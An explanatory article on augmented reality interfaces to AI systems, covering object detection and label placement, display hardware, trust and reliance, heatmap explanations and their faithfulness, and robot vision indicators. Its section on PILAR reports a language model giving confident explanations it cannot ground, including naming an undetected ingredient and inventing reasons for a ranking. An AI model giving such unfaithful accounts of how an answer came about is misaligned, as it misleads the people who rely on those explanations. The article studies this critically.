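# Augmented reality interfaces between people and AI systems: inspection, reliance and misleading overlays

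## What an augmented reality interface to an AI system consists of

Augmented reality (AR) places computer-generated content, called an *overlay*, in a person's view of the physical world. An overlay can be a text label, a highlight around an object, a three-dimensional model or a picture that changes how something looks. People view it through glasses, a headset or a phone screen. Some authors use "mixed reality" only for systems in which virtual objects interact with physical ones, but AR in the wide sense includes those systems too.

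For most of its history, AR showed material that someone had prepared in advance for a known object or place. AI models now do much of that work while the person looks around. A vision model recognises what is in front of the camera, and a language model may write the text that appears beside it. The display can also show information about the AI system itself, such as which objects it has detected, which part of the image its answer depended on, or a robot's planned path.

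### From camera frame to label

In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) used a scene in which someone wearing a headset opens a pantry to see what there is for dinner, and an assistant labels a can of beans. They told participants in their experiments that the assistant detects groceries to recommend recipes and shopping, and that its detector sometimes fails on beans and salt.

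The chain starts when the headset, a Meta Quest 3, sends live colour images from its camera over the network to a desktop computer. The headset also tracks its position and orientation in the room, together called its *pose*, by following visual features of the surroundings and combining them with motion sensor readings.

An object detector on the desktop computer processes the frame. Stanescu and colleagues mainly used YOLO, a family of neural networks built for speed. For each object, the detector returns a rectangle in pixel coordinates, a class name ("beans") and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards detections that score below a threshold. The researchers chose a rather low threshold of 0.3 to capture weak detections as well. The designer of a kitchen assistant would presumably choose a higher one and accept that some cans get no label. A plain label doesn't show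 the wearer the score or the threshold.

Another limit of most conventional detectors is that they find only the categories in their training data (Zhang, Todi and colleagues, 2026, *Gazeify Then Voiceify*), so they may label a can of chickpeas as beans or another known product, or miss it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, loosens this limit. The pantry system can run one to let the wearer ask questions about the scene. Such models are generally larger and slower than conventional detectors, use more power, and give less stable predictions from one frame to the next.

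The output so far lies on a flat image. To put the label on the can, the software needs the can's place in the room, and for this it uses depth. It casts a ray from the camera through the relevant pixel and finds where the ray first meets a surface in the headset's depth map, an image that records distances instead of colours. If c is the camera's position at the moment of capture, r the direction of the ray in room coordinates (a vector of length one) and s the distance to the surface, the label belongs at

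P = c + s·r

An error in s is hard to notice at first. Suppose the can is 2 m away and the ray just misses it and hits the wall 30 cm behind. From where the wearer stands, the label still covers the can. If the wearer steps half a metre to the side, the label appears to slide about 6.5 cm across the shelf, nearly the width of a can.

Last, the headset draws the label. For every display frame, it uses the head's current pose to compute where P lies relative to the head, then draws the label at that spot for each eye. Drawing runs separately from recognition, so slow recognition does not freeze the view. The pantry system computes only about four heatmaps a second, which mark the image regions that mattered to the detector, while the display refreshes at the headset's full frame rate.

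A wearer who sees "beans" over a can of pet food cannot tell from the label which stage failed. The detector may have mistaken the pet food for beans. Something similar happened in the pantry, where features the detector associated with beans also appeared on a similar-looking can of pet food. The detector may equally have found the beans correctly, and the software may have put the label one can too far to the left.

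### See-through and passthrough displays

See-through glasses add light to the wearer's direct view of the world. XREAL's Aura glasses (XREAL, 2026) and Snap's Specs both use transparent lenses to do this. Passthrough headsets, such as the Quest 3, cover the eyes with screens that show a camera image of the surroundings.

See-through glasses can add light at a chosen spot but cannot block it there, so black labels are invisible, pale ones wash out in sunlight, and objects show through the overlays in front of them. Snap's lenses can darken in ten seconds, according to Tom's Guide's *'New type of computer'* (2026), but this dims the whole view rather than just the patch behind a label. In a passthrough headset, software processes every pixel the wearer sees. Overlays can therefore be fully opaque, and a program can paint over a can on a pantry shelf, replace its label or remove it from view.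 The wearer's vision is also limited by the camera's resolution, poor performance in dim light and lag. If the headset fails, the wearer sees nothing, whereas the pantry would still be visible through see-through glasses.

Both types cover only part of what the eyes can see. Snap's *SPECS AR Glasses Begin Shipping* (2026) reports a field of view of 51 degrees, which spans about 1.9 m at a distance of 2 m but only 48 cm at half a metre from a shelf. If the figure refers to the diagonal, as manufacturers' figures often do, the width is smaller. A can may therefore lack a label because the detector missed it or because it lies outside the display.

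### Registration and delay

*Registration* means keeping an overlay aligned with the physical object or place it concerns. It matters most for *embedded visualisation*, in which information appears on or in the thing it describes rather than on a separate panel. Stanescu and colleagues built both kinds of display for the same headset, one with coloured points on cans and the other with flat pictures on a virtual panel. A misalignment of ten centimetres is harmless for the panel but puts an embedded label on the wrong can.

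Delay is a common cause of bad registration, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose that 50 milliseconds pass between the camera frame and the finished label, and that the software draws the label where the can was in the old frame, ignoring how far the head has turned since. If the head turns at angular speed ω and the delay is τ, the label is off by the angle θ = ω·τ. At distance d it misses its target by d·tan θ. With a head turning at 100 degrees a second,

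θ = 100 × 0.05 = 5 degrees, and 2 m × tan 5° ≈ 17 cm.

A food can is seven or eight centimetres wide, so the label lands about two cans along the shelf from the one it describes. A slower model that produces four results a second would have a delay of about a quarter of a second, which gives an error of 25 degrees, or more than 90 cm at the same distance.

In the equation for P, both c and r describe the camera at the moment of capture. The software can therefore correct for later head movement by storing that pose with the frame and using it to compute P when the model's result comes back. The label still appears late, but it appears on the can, so a model that delivers a few results a second can still drive a usable AR display.

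The stored pose doesn't help when the object has moved. If someone lifts the can at half a metre a second, the label is 2.5 cm behind after 50 milliseconds and 12.5 cm behind after a quarter of a second, and the gap grows until the system tracks the can or detects it again. The pantry system's mode for reviewing a session afterwards works only with static objects, because the software accumulates heatmaps without tracking the objects they belong to.

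A shorter delay remains between measuring the head's pose and getting light to the eye. Through see-through glasses, the wearer sees the physical world without delay, so even a small lag makes an overlay appear to drift against its background. To reduce this, devices try to predict where the head will be when the light leaves the display. A passthrough headset can keep the camera image and the overlay in step, but it shows both late. Tom's Guide lists a 7-millisecond response time under tracking for Snap's glasses. If that were the whole delay from movement to light, which is unclear from the listing, the label in the example would be 0.7 degrees off, or about 2.4 cm at 2 m. Experimenters have used delayed cues to study how such lag affects people's use of advice.

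### Overlays about the world and overlays about the AI

A headset can mark a can to show that it contains salt, or to show which part of the label the detector relied on. The two marks can look much alike. The wearer can check the first by reading the can or tasting its contents, but examining the can cannot verify the second, because it concerns a computation on another machine.

The second usually takes the form of a *saliency map*, a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Stanescu and colleagues draw theirs directly on the groceries, an approach they call situated explainability. Such an overlay is useful only to the extent that it is a *faithful explanation*, one that reflects what produced the output and isn't just plausible. A bright patch over the printed word "beans" looks plausible even if the detector didn't use the word. Text explanations carry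 the same risk when a separate language model writes them from the detector's output, and the researchers note that these explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful.

An overlay about the world can be correct even when the AI produced it for a poor reason. For example, a detector may correctly label a can of salt because the can is round. An accurate overlay about the AI would warn the wearer that the detector may also label the next round can as salt.

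A wearer constantly needs to know which object the AI system takes a question to be about. Zhang and colleagues studied this for glasses that have no display. The wearer looks at an object and pinches two fingers together, and the software selects whatever the gaze seems to rest on. The glasses then describe the selection aloud so that the wearer can correct it by voice. Gaze alone picked the right object in 53% of trials, and voice commands repaired 58% of the remaining errors, for a total of about 80%. The spoken descriptions tended to be wrong or ambiguous when the object was small or when several similar objects stood close together, and both conditions occur on a pantry shelf. An outline around the selected can would show the wearer the same information at a glance, provided it stayed aligned with the can.

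### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, as Stanescu and colleagues did. For example, a wearer expresses trust by ticking "agree" beside a statement that the assistant is dependable.

*Reliance* is what a person does with the system's advice. A wearer relies on the overlay if it labels a can "beans" and they empty the can into the pot without reading the printed label. People can report high trust and still read every can, and people who distrust the assistant may follow it because they are in a hurry. Measuring reliance therefore requires a record of people's choices, which a questionnaire cannot replace.

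Reliance is good or bad depending on whether the advice was right. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, as when the assistant labels pet food "beans" and the wearer opens it for dinner. *Under-reliance* is rejecting right advice for a worse choice, as when the assistant correctly labels the salt but the wearer doubts the label and takes the sugar.

The overall rate at which people follow advice does not show this difference. Suppose an assistant labels 100 cans, 80 of them correctly, and two wearers each accept 80 labels. The first accepts all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. The second accepts 64 correct labels and 16 wrong ones, and so over-relies on 80% of the wrong labels and under-relies on 20% of the correct ones. To tell the two wearers apart, an experimenter has to know the right answer on every trial and include enough trials on which the AI is wrong.

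### What people can buy in late 2026

Most AI glasses on sale have no display, so they cannot show overlays. They have a camera, microphones and speakers, and they answer aloud. The third generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, unveiled in September, costs $449, according to Mint's *Meta unveils $1,299 VR glasses with eye tracking* (2026). The first glasses from Google and Samsung start at $395 and go on sale in the United States and Korea on 10 December, according to The Korea Times' *Preorders open for Samsung, Google, Gentle Monster smart glasses* (2026). Models with a display are due in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Samsung take on Meta with AI smart glasses*. In the pantry example, glasses without a display take the camera frame and deliver the model's answer, but do none of the later steps.

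A smaller group of glasses puts a little screen in the wearer's view. The best known is the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which costs $799. Meta extended its sale to Canada and the UK in September and to France, Italy and Germany from 13 October (Meta, 2026). The screen shows directions and calendar entries, and will soon show notifications from the phone. It does not attach this information to objects, so it has to identify them in words. Meta's new walking directions, for example, tell the wearer to turn left at the yellow house. Even Realities, a smaller maker, sells the G2, which has a small monochrome display. It can transcribe a conversation, but it has no camera, so it cannot recognise an object such as a can.

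Devices that anchor virtual content to the room cost more. Snap's Specs cost $2,195, compared with $3,699 for Apple's Vision Pro headset, according to The Business Times' *Snap tries to sell consumers on the idea of US$2,195 smart glasses* (2026). They began shipping on 3 December, and new orders will ship in 2027. The Specs need no separate computer, but their battery lasts nearly one hour in continuous AR use. XREAL's Aura, which keeps its battery and processor in a separate puck, went on sale on 28 October, with shipping expected from mid-November. It has a 70-degree field of view and a list price of $1,279, according to Engadget's *The Xreal Aura smartglasses are now on sale* (2026). Meta's lightweight VR glasses, at $1,299, will arrive in spring 2027.

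The research firm Counterpoint found that glasses without displays made up 96% of AI glasses shipments in the first half of 2026 (Tang, 2026, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*). The size of the whole market is less clear. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) estimates that 4.2 million units shipped in the half-year, 3.4 million of them from Meta, and that the market grew 127%, while Counterpoint reports growth of 263%. Meta and its eyewear partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million AI frames in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. Counterpoint estimates that Meta's shipments in the first half of 2026 were up 260% on the year and 22% on the previous half-year (FutureFive, 2026, *Meta dominates AI glasses market as shipments surge 263%*). If shipments roughly matched sales in 2025, those growth rates imply that Meta shipped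 about 6.4 million pairs in the first half of 2026, nearly twice Omdia's number, so the two firms are almost certainly counting different things.

Growth has since slowed. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, which include its hearing glasses, rose 20% at constant exchange rates to €486 million in the third quarter, according to Boursorama's *EssilorLuxottica tiré par l'Asie et les lunettes connectées au 3e trimestre* (2026). The Austrian magazine trend's *EssilorLuxottica im dritten Quartal mit mehr Umsatz* (2026) describes smart-glasses sales as slowing after a strong start to the year.

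Headsets are in decline. Omdia counts them with tethered display glasses, which people use mostly as a private screen for films and games. Combined shipments fell 38.7% to 1.9 million in the first half of 2026, and demand for the Quest 3 continued to weaken, according to Cyprus Mail's *Consumers swap bulky VR headsets for lightweight XR glasses* (2026). Stanescu and colleagues ran both of their pantry studies on the Quest 3. Participants saw the shelf through a camera, with opaque overlays, while a desktop computer did the recognition. Almost nobody who bought AI glasses this year could run that system on them, and the same heatmaps would be fainter and more sensitive to lag on see-through glasses such as the Specs.

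## Showing why a model gave its answer

A wearer who sees the label "beans" on a can of pet food may want to know why the detector chose it. An AR system can show a heatmap on the can or a written reason beside it. Either can mislead the wearer, in ways that depend on how the system generates the explanation.

### How LayerCAM makes a heatmap

Stanescu and colleagues compute the heatmaps in their pantry system with LayerCAM, a class activation mapping method. Such methods trace a network's score for one class back to regions of the image.

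A convolutional network, long the standard for recognising images, processes a picture in a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels. Every number in a grid is an *activation*, which measures how strongly the channel's visual pattern is present in that part of the picture. Training determines the patterns, without anyone assigning them. One channel may come to respond to lettering and another to curved edges. Later layers have coarser grids and respond to larger, more object-like patterns. The network computes a score for each class from the last of these layers.

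LayerCAM combines the activations with their *gradients*. An activation's gradient is the rate at which the chosen score, here the one for beans, would rise if that activation increased slightly. A negative gradient means the score would fall. A single backward pass through the network can compute all the gradients, so the method is fast enough for live use.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives the formula. Let y be the score for the chosen class and Aₖ(i, j) the activation of channel k at grid position (i, j). The value of the heatmap at that position is

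M(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j) )

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. So LayerCAM weights each activation by the positive part of its gradient, adds up the results over all channels and sets any negative total to zero. The software then rescales the totals to a fixed range and stretches the grid to the size of the image.

Take a grid with only three cells and two channels, and let the chosen class be beans:

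| Cell | Activation, channel 1 | Gradient, channel 1 | Activation, channel 2 | Gradient, channel 2 | LayerCAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Right | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The left cell gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5. In the middle cell, LayerCAM replaces the gradient of −0.5 with zero, which leaves 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 1.2. The right cell gets 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. Dividing each result by the largest gives brightnesses of 1, 0.8 and 0.2.

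Grad-CAM, an older and better-known method, gives each channel a single weight, the average of its gradients. In the example, the weights are 0.4 and −0.1, which give the cells values of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The right cell is now brighter than the middle one, although small changes to the right cell's activations would barely affect the score. LayerCAM avoids this by giving every position its own weight (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, 2023).

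Local weights also make it easier to use earlier layers, whose grids are finer but noisier. Dong and colleagues measured how well heatmaps outline objects in a standard photo collection. The score is the area shared by the heatmap region and the object, as a percentage of the total area they cover together. Grad-CAM reached 25.3%. LayerCAM reached 26.1% with one layer and 30.8% with five layers combined.

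In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues set out to locate objects more precisely than earlier heatmaps could, and they tested their method on locating and outlining objects. Stanescu and colleagues chose it because it locates objects well, which matters because a wearer may inspect objects of very different sizes. Cai's tests give reasons to doubt that a method good at locating objects is also good at explaining decisions.

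### From the heatmap to the shelf

In live mode, the software draws the bright pixels of each heatmap as red points on the objects while the wearer looks around. Each heatmap is computed for one chosen class. A filter thins out dense clusters, and the points fade after a few seconds to keep the view clear. The wearer can also switch on boxes that show what the detector has found.

Red points outside any box are often the most informative. They mark features that count towards the class but are too weak to trigger a detection. On a cluttered desk, the buttons of a controller lit up when the chosen class was "remote control", although the detector did not report a remote there. Someone testing the detector could take this as a warning of a future false detection.

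The system stores each heatmap with the camera's position and orientation. In review mode, the wearer sees all the points from a session at once and can colour them by viewpoint. People often look at a shelf repeatedly from nearly the same place, so the software groups viewpoints within 15 cm and 15 degrees of each other. Arrows show the direction from which the camera captured each point, and the wearer can switch groups off one by one. If points appear on the pet food only in views from the left, the cause may be something visible only from that side, such as glare or a fold in the label.

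To point out errors, the software needs correct labels for the objects. The wearer supplies each label by placing a three-dimensional box around the object by hand and typing its name. The software projects this box onto the camera image and compares it with the detector's box, again by dividing the shared area by the combined area. Two boxes of equal size that overlap across two thirds of their width score 0.5. A score above a set threshold counts as a match.

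A match counts as a correct detection if the name is right and as a misclassification if it is wrong. Detecting beans where there are none is a false positive, and missing beans that are there is a false negative. The review mode highlights the areas where these errors occurred, and a banner shows the totals for the session.

The same boxes can label new training pictures. The software projects the corners of the box into each frame and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all. The rectangle is usually too large, so a segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects, trims it to fit. This lets a wearer who finds an angle that causes errors record the can from that angle and have labelled images for training in the same session. Stanescu and colleagues do not report retraining a detector on such images, so it is unclear how many errors this would fix.

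### Two studies with AI practitioners

Six people took part in the first study, which was exploratory. Five rated their experience with machine learning as advanced or expert. Participants learned the system on the cluttered desk, then inspected the pantry detector while thinking aloud. They noticed things they might have missed in a set of test images. One saw that the detector responded to a poster on the wall and at first thought the poster was a deliberate attempt to fool it. Another saw that much of the heat shown on the can of beans was over the text and guessed that the text mattered. Several found the interface confusing, so the researchers simplified it before the second study.

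The second study compared the system with a more usual 2D interface. Sixteen other people with AI experience used both in a balanced order, one for a can of beans and the other for a can of salt. In the AR condition they inspected the detector live, with heatmaps on the objects, while in the 2D condition they viewed heatmaps over pre-recorded test images on a flat panel. They wore the headset in both, so its weight and image quality could not account for any difference.

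After each condition, the participants filled in questionnaires, including one that NASA developed to measure workload. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two interfaces were equal.

| Measure | 2D images | AR | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (lower is better) | 6.19 | 8.02 | 0.001 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 78.67 | 74.83 | 0.312 |
| Trust | 3.72 | 3.59 | 0.497 |
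| Number who preferred it | 3 | 13 | 0.021 |

Participants also rated the AR version about one standard deviation more engaging. Of the parts of the workload questionnaire, only effort differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

The differences in usability and trust were not significant, but this is weak evidence that the interfaces are equal. With 16 people, such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The average for trust may also hide changes in opposite directions, both of which may have been reasonable. In the interviews, some participants said they trusted the detector more because they now understood its limits, and one trusted it less after discovering more problems.

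The preference for AR is hard to interpret because the two conditions differed in several ways. The AR condition was live, let people walk around and offered more functions, while the 2D condition used a fixed set of images. The study didn't test a flat panel showing heatmaps over live video, which would also have given immediate feedback. The results therefore support exploring a detector live over browsing stored images, but they don't show how much placing the heatmaps on the objects contributed.

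Novelty may also have contributed. Stanescu and colleagues doubt this, because participants with more AR experience rated the AR version as more usable and less tiring. But those ratings measure ease of use, and people can like an interface because it is new even if it is hard to use.

Participants said they understood the model better with AR, but neither study measured whether they diagnosed the detector more accurately. One participant concluded from the heatmaps that the salt detector responded to round objects in general. This is plausible, since heat appeared on every round object, but the study did not check such conclusions against the detector or count how many were right in each condition.

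### Deciding when to explain, what to say and how to show it

A developer testing a detector may want heatmaps on all the time, but someone cooking dinner probably does not. Xu, Yu and colleagues, most of them at Meta Reality Labs, proposed a framework for such everyday cases in *XAIR* (2023), three years before the pantry system. They based it on a review of more than 100 papers, a survey of over 500 people about the explanations they would want in various AR scenarios, and three workshops with 12 experts in all.

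In the paper's running example, which is similar to the pantry one, a man opens his fridge and his glasses suggest roast chicken with mashed cauliflower. The explanation shown beside the recipe is that it suits his high-protein diet and uses ingredients he already has.

XAIR divides the design of this explanation into three decisions. The first is when to explain, and Xu and colleagues separate having an explanation available from showing it. Earlier research favours having one available because it gives people more control. Showing it every time takes attention and can overwhelm people who are not experts. The system can instead wait for a request, or use its sensors to infer when the wearer needs help. For example, a cook who stares at the suggestion for several seconds might need an explanation, unlike one who reaches for the chicken straight away.

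The other two decisions are what the explanation contains, including how much detail it gives, and how the system presents it, for example as text, speech or a highlight on the chicken itself. All three decisions depend on the wearer's state and surroundings, the goals of the wearer and the system, and how much the wearer knows about AI. Xu and colleagues argue that AR needs its own framework because a headset can measure far more of these factors than a phone can. The possible sensors they list include eye and face trackers, an outward-facing camera and electrodes that record brain activity.

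Ten designers used the framework to plan explanations for two everyday scenarios and found it helpful. The researchers then built a working AR system from the designers' proposals, and 12 people who tried it found it easy to use, transparent and trustworthy.

These results concern how people perceived the explanations. XAIR offers guidance on presenting the output of an explanation technique but, as Stanescu and colleagues point out, takes the technique itself as given. A designer could follow every guideline and still present a false reason. In the fridge example, the glasses could show a concise, well-timed explanation next to the right ingredients even though the recommender had ranked the dish first because it was popular.

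### Explanations in words

Stanescu and colleagues also asked the six practitioners in the first pantry study whether a language model should add written explanations to the heatmaps. Four said no, worrying about clutter and expecting the model to invent problems or meanings. The other two saw some use for text as an addition, one of them for people without a technical background. The researchers decided not to include written explanations.

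*PILAR* (Kundu, Ahmed and Hoque, 2025) presents a system for people without that background. It runs on a phone that the user points at the food in a fridge. A detector trained on 36 common ingredients labels what it finds, and an outside recipe service returns a ranked list of dishes that suit the ingredients and the user's diet. The top recipe appears as a card floating near the food. The user can then ask questions, such as why the system chose this recipe or why it did not suggest beef.

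GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, generates the answers. The software prompts it for a concise, logical and personalised explanation, giving it the user's diet and health goal, the detected ingredients, the recipe's name and tags, and the question. Kundu and colleagues present this as an extension of XAIR that also covers who an explanation is for and where that person is.

They compared the language model with a version that filled in sentence templates with the output of established explanation methods. One of these, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a result. Another, DICE, searches for changes to the input that would have led to a different result. Sixteen volunteers, with a mean age of 23.6, used both versions and asked each the same kinds of question.

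Participants finished in 163 seconds on average with the language model and 310.2 seconds with the fixed sentences. That is 47% less time, although Kundu and colleagues report a reduction of roughly 40%. Part of the difference was probably time spent waiting for the computer. In their example screens, the language model took 3 seconds to explain a recipe of chickpeas and potatoes, while the established methods took 83 seconds. One such wait would account for more than half of the difference.

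The ratings also favoured the language model on every measure. The gap was largest for trust, at 4.48 out of 5 against 2.25. It was smallest for transparency, which measured participants' reported understanding of how the system made its decisions, at 4.16 against 3.31. So the natural-language explanations raised confidence in the recommendations considerably more than they raised people's sense of knowing where they came from.

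Even that sense had little basis, because the recipe service ranks the dishes and the language model has no access to how it does so. The model receives the inputs and the result, and writes a sentence connecting them. If the service had ranked a dish first because a food company paid for the position, the model would still have written that the dish was balanced and high in fibre. Both statements could be true without being the reason for the dish's rank.

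A second kind of problem in the example screens is an explanation that mentions an undetected ingredient. The language model's explanation for the chickpea and potato dish was that it had a good combination of ingredients, "such as chickpeas, potatoes, and spinach". The detected ingredients included chickpeas and potatoes, but not spinach. The recipe may call for spinach, or the language model may have made it up. A user reading the card cannot tell which, and may search the fridge for spinach that isn't there.

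Fixed sentence templates can also produce wrong explanations. The version with established methods explained that it had not suggested beef because beef was unsuitable for a list of diets that included dairy-free, gluten-free and peanut-free ones. Beef contains no dairy, gluten or peanuts. The software appears to have inserted all the recommended recipe's tags into the sentence, whether or not they were relevant. The clumsy wording makes this error easier to spot than an invented reason, which may be part of why people trusted that version less.

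Kundu and colleagues did not test whether either kind of explanation matched what the recipe service had done. The company that runs the service could test this because it can inspect the ranking. Outside researchers would have to change the inputs and see how the ranking changes. A language model's account of its own reasoning may also be inaccurate, even though no second model is involved.

### Testing explanations for faithfulness

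A heatmap is more likely than PILAR's sentences to reflect how the detector reached its answer, because its values come from the detector itself. But it shows only which parts of the image influenced the detector. A bright patch on the front of the pet food can could mean that the detector responded to the printed words, the colours or the layout of the label. The participant who saw heat over the text on the beans can said only that there might be some information there. A wearer who concludes that the detector reads labels is inferring more than the heatmap shows.

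The location can mislead too. In the worked example, the first channel of the middle cell adds 1.2 to the beans score and the second takes away 1.5, so the cell counts slightly against beans. LayerCAM still gives it 80% of full brightness, because the formula discards the negative gradient before adding up the channels.

Cai criticises this step using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add when players join in random order. Cai treats each grid position as a player and the class score as the payoff. If the score is linear in the activations, a position adds the same amount whenever it joins, which is the sum over channels of gradient times activation, with the signs kept. For the middle cell this is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. A method that followed this reasoning would remove negative values only after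 summing, so the middle cell would be dark. Real networks are not linear, so this sum only approximates the Shapley value for them, but LayerCAM differs from the Shapley value even in the linear case.

Cai illustrates the consequence with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The heatmaps are meant to explain the score for a kind of orchid, the network's lowest-ranked class, so they should not centre on the animals. Cai finds that LayerCAM and several related methods tend to mark whatever is in the foreground, and describes them as good at locating objects but unreliable as explanations. In a pantry, such a method would highlight cans even when they had little to do with the score.

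Despite this criticism, the heatmaps are not arbitrary. Cai also compared heatmaps across 12 networks and 50,000 photographs. For one measure, Cai darkened each photograph except where the heatmap was bright, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. A good heatmap keeps the important parts, so the fall should be small. With one widely used network, confidence fell by 19% for LayerCAM, 17% for Grad-CAM and 68% for heatmaps made with random weights. By this measure, LayerCAM finds regions that matter, though slightly less well than the older Grad-CAM.

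However, the result depends on the network and the layer. For Swin Transformers, a type of attention-based network, LayerCAM did well when Cai used the layer just before the final averaging step. With an earlier layer in the same block, it did no better than random weights on the three main measures. The pantry system can also run a transformer-based detector and a vision-language model. Cai did not test either, and good results from one network may not carry over to them.

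The measures also have faults. A heatmap that gives almost every pixel the same weight scores almost perfectly on three of Cai's six measures, even though it explains nothing, because it hardly darkens the photograph and confidence barely falls. Cai concludes that the field needs better measures. Overlap with the object's outline, which Dong and colleagues measured, is no substitute, because a faithful heatmap can score badly on it. If a detector recognises beans by the shelf they stand on, for example, a faithful heatmap should highlight the shelf, which lies outside the beans' outline.

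Another difficulty is that people usually want to know why the detector chose one answer over another. The pantry system maps the score for a single class, so it marks the features that speak for beans, including any that speak equally for pet food. Cai shows what happens if the software starts from the probability of the class instead. For Grad-CAM, and before negative values drop out, the heatmap then becomes

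E = p_c · Σ p_k (E_c − E_k)

where the sum runs over all the other classes k, p stands for the probability of a class, and E_c and E_k are the heatmaps for the raw scores. Features that beans and pet food share cancel out in the difference, and what remains is whatever favoured beans. The method fails when the network is almost certain. With one photograph of an axolotl, the probabilities of all other classes were so close to zero that the heatmap faded to nothing. Cai's remedy is to add the heatmap for the raw score back in.

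Heatmaps can also change when nothing relevant has changed. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed some participants that a slight rotation, blur or change in brightness in a photograph of a skin lesion can greatly alter both the AI system's classification and its heatmap. A headset camera produces all three whenever the wearer moves. Collecting heatmaps from many viewpoints, as the pantry system's review mode does, should make it easier to tell a stable pattern from a passing one.

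In that study, Ventura and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people's trust follows the quality of the predictions. 418 people in the UK each judged 15 cases. For each case, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heatmap. The researchers found no sign that trust came to match performance more closely over the 15 cases, and warning people about the effect of small distortions made only a small and inconsistent difference.

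This can't be attributed to the heatmaps, because every participant saw them and the study can't separate their effect from that of the two scores. Participants also never found out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. Still, one case shows that a heatmap can cover the right spot when the prediction deserves little confidence. The heatmap overlapped 90% with an outline drawn by experts and the melanoma score was 98 out of 100, but the reliability score was only 11 because the image was unlike those the model had learned from.

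AR lets wearers test an explanation by changing the scene, which they cannot do with stored images. Stanescu and colleagues suggest that wearers cover or move objects and watch how the detector responds. If a wearer suspects that the word "beans" on a can matters, they can put a strip of plain paper over it. If the detection persists, the word was not necessary. The paper also adds a new object to the image, so a careful tester would cover an unimportant part of the can for comparison.

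The same approach works for PILAR's sentences. A user who reads that the system recommended a dish for its fibre can remove the fibre goal from their profile and ask for recipes again. If the same dish still comes first, fibre was probably not the reason the system recommended it.

Such tests would be easier if the display showed the detector's confidence, as some participants in the second pantry study requested. Without it, a wearer who covers the word can see whether the detection disappears, but would miss a drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, because both values are above the system's threshold of 0.3.

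## Showing what a robot sees and plans, and correcting it

Much of what a robot computes is easier to check than a heatmap because it concerns places in the room rather than the workings of a model. An AR headset can overlay a robot's planned path on the room, so the wearer can see whether anything is in the way before the robot moves.

Suppose someone asks a one-armed kitchen robot to put a mug in the fridge. An overlay can show four things:

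- what the robot can sense, which depends on where its cameras point. The mug may be outside their view.
- what the robot believes is there, meaning the objects and obstacles in its internal map. The map may have the wrong name for the mug, or lack a glass that stands next to it.
- where the robot will move. The arm's path may run through the glass.
- what the robot will do next. If it picks up the mug first, it has no free hand to open the fridge.

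An overlay that shows only one of these hides faults in the others. For example, if the map labels a jug as the mug, the arm's path to the jug will look reasonable.

### What the robot can sense

People have a horizontal field of view of more than 180 degrees, while a typical robot camera covers less than 60. Yet people tend to assume that a robot with a head and two eyes sees what they would see in its place. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, tested four ways to correct this assumption. They used Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 m tall whose camera covers 54.4 degrees. At a distance of 1 m, the camera covers a strip about 1.03 m wide, a little over half the width of the tables in the study.

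The first indicator deepens the robot's eye sockets. The software draws each eyeball further back in the head until the lines from its centre past the two edges of the socket form an angle of 54.4 degrees. For a socket 4 cm wide, this puts the centre of the eyeball 2 cm / tan 27.2° ≈ 3.9 cm behind the opening. The second indicator adds blocks on both sides of the eyes, like blinkers on a horse. The third extends these blocks into long panels that reach from the head to the table. The last places walls on the table at the edges of the robot's view, unconnected to the robot.

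Forty-one people aged 18 to 30 assembled a model aeroplane while wearing Microsoft's HoloLens 2, a see-through headset. They needed four objects from the table in front of the robot. For each one, they asked the robot to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. The researchers never told them whether a guess was right. Everyone made one guess without an indicator, one with each of the two indicators at the eyes, and the last with either the panels or the walls.

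| Indicator | People | Correct guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 66% | 9.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 41 | 85% | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 41 | 71% | 9.5 s |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 21 | 81% | 6.6 s |
| Walls on the table | 20 | 95% | 11.4 s |

The walls on the table gave the best accuracy but took 4.9 seconds longer to read than the panels. No other difference in time was conclusive, including the one between the walls and having no indicator. Some participants took a while to work out how the walls related to the robot. One did so by imagining their own arms as the walls and noticing what they could no longer see.

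The panels were quick to read, but four people misread them. On the see-through display, the objects behind the panels remained visible. These four took the panels for beams coming out of the robot's eyes and concluded that the robot could see whatever lay inside. Their average confidence was 6.5 out of 7. Wang and colleagues suggest using a passthrough headset or changing the panels' triangular shape.

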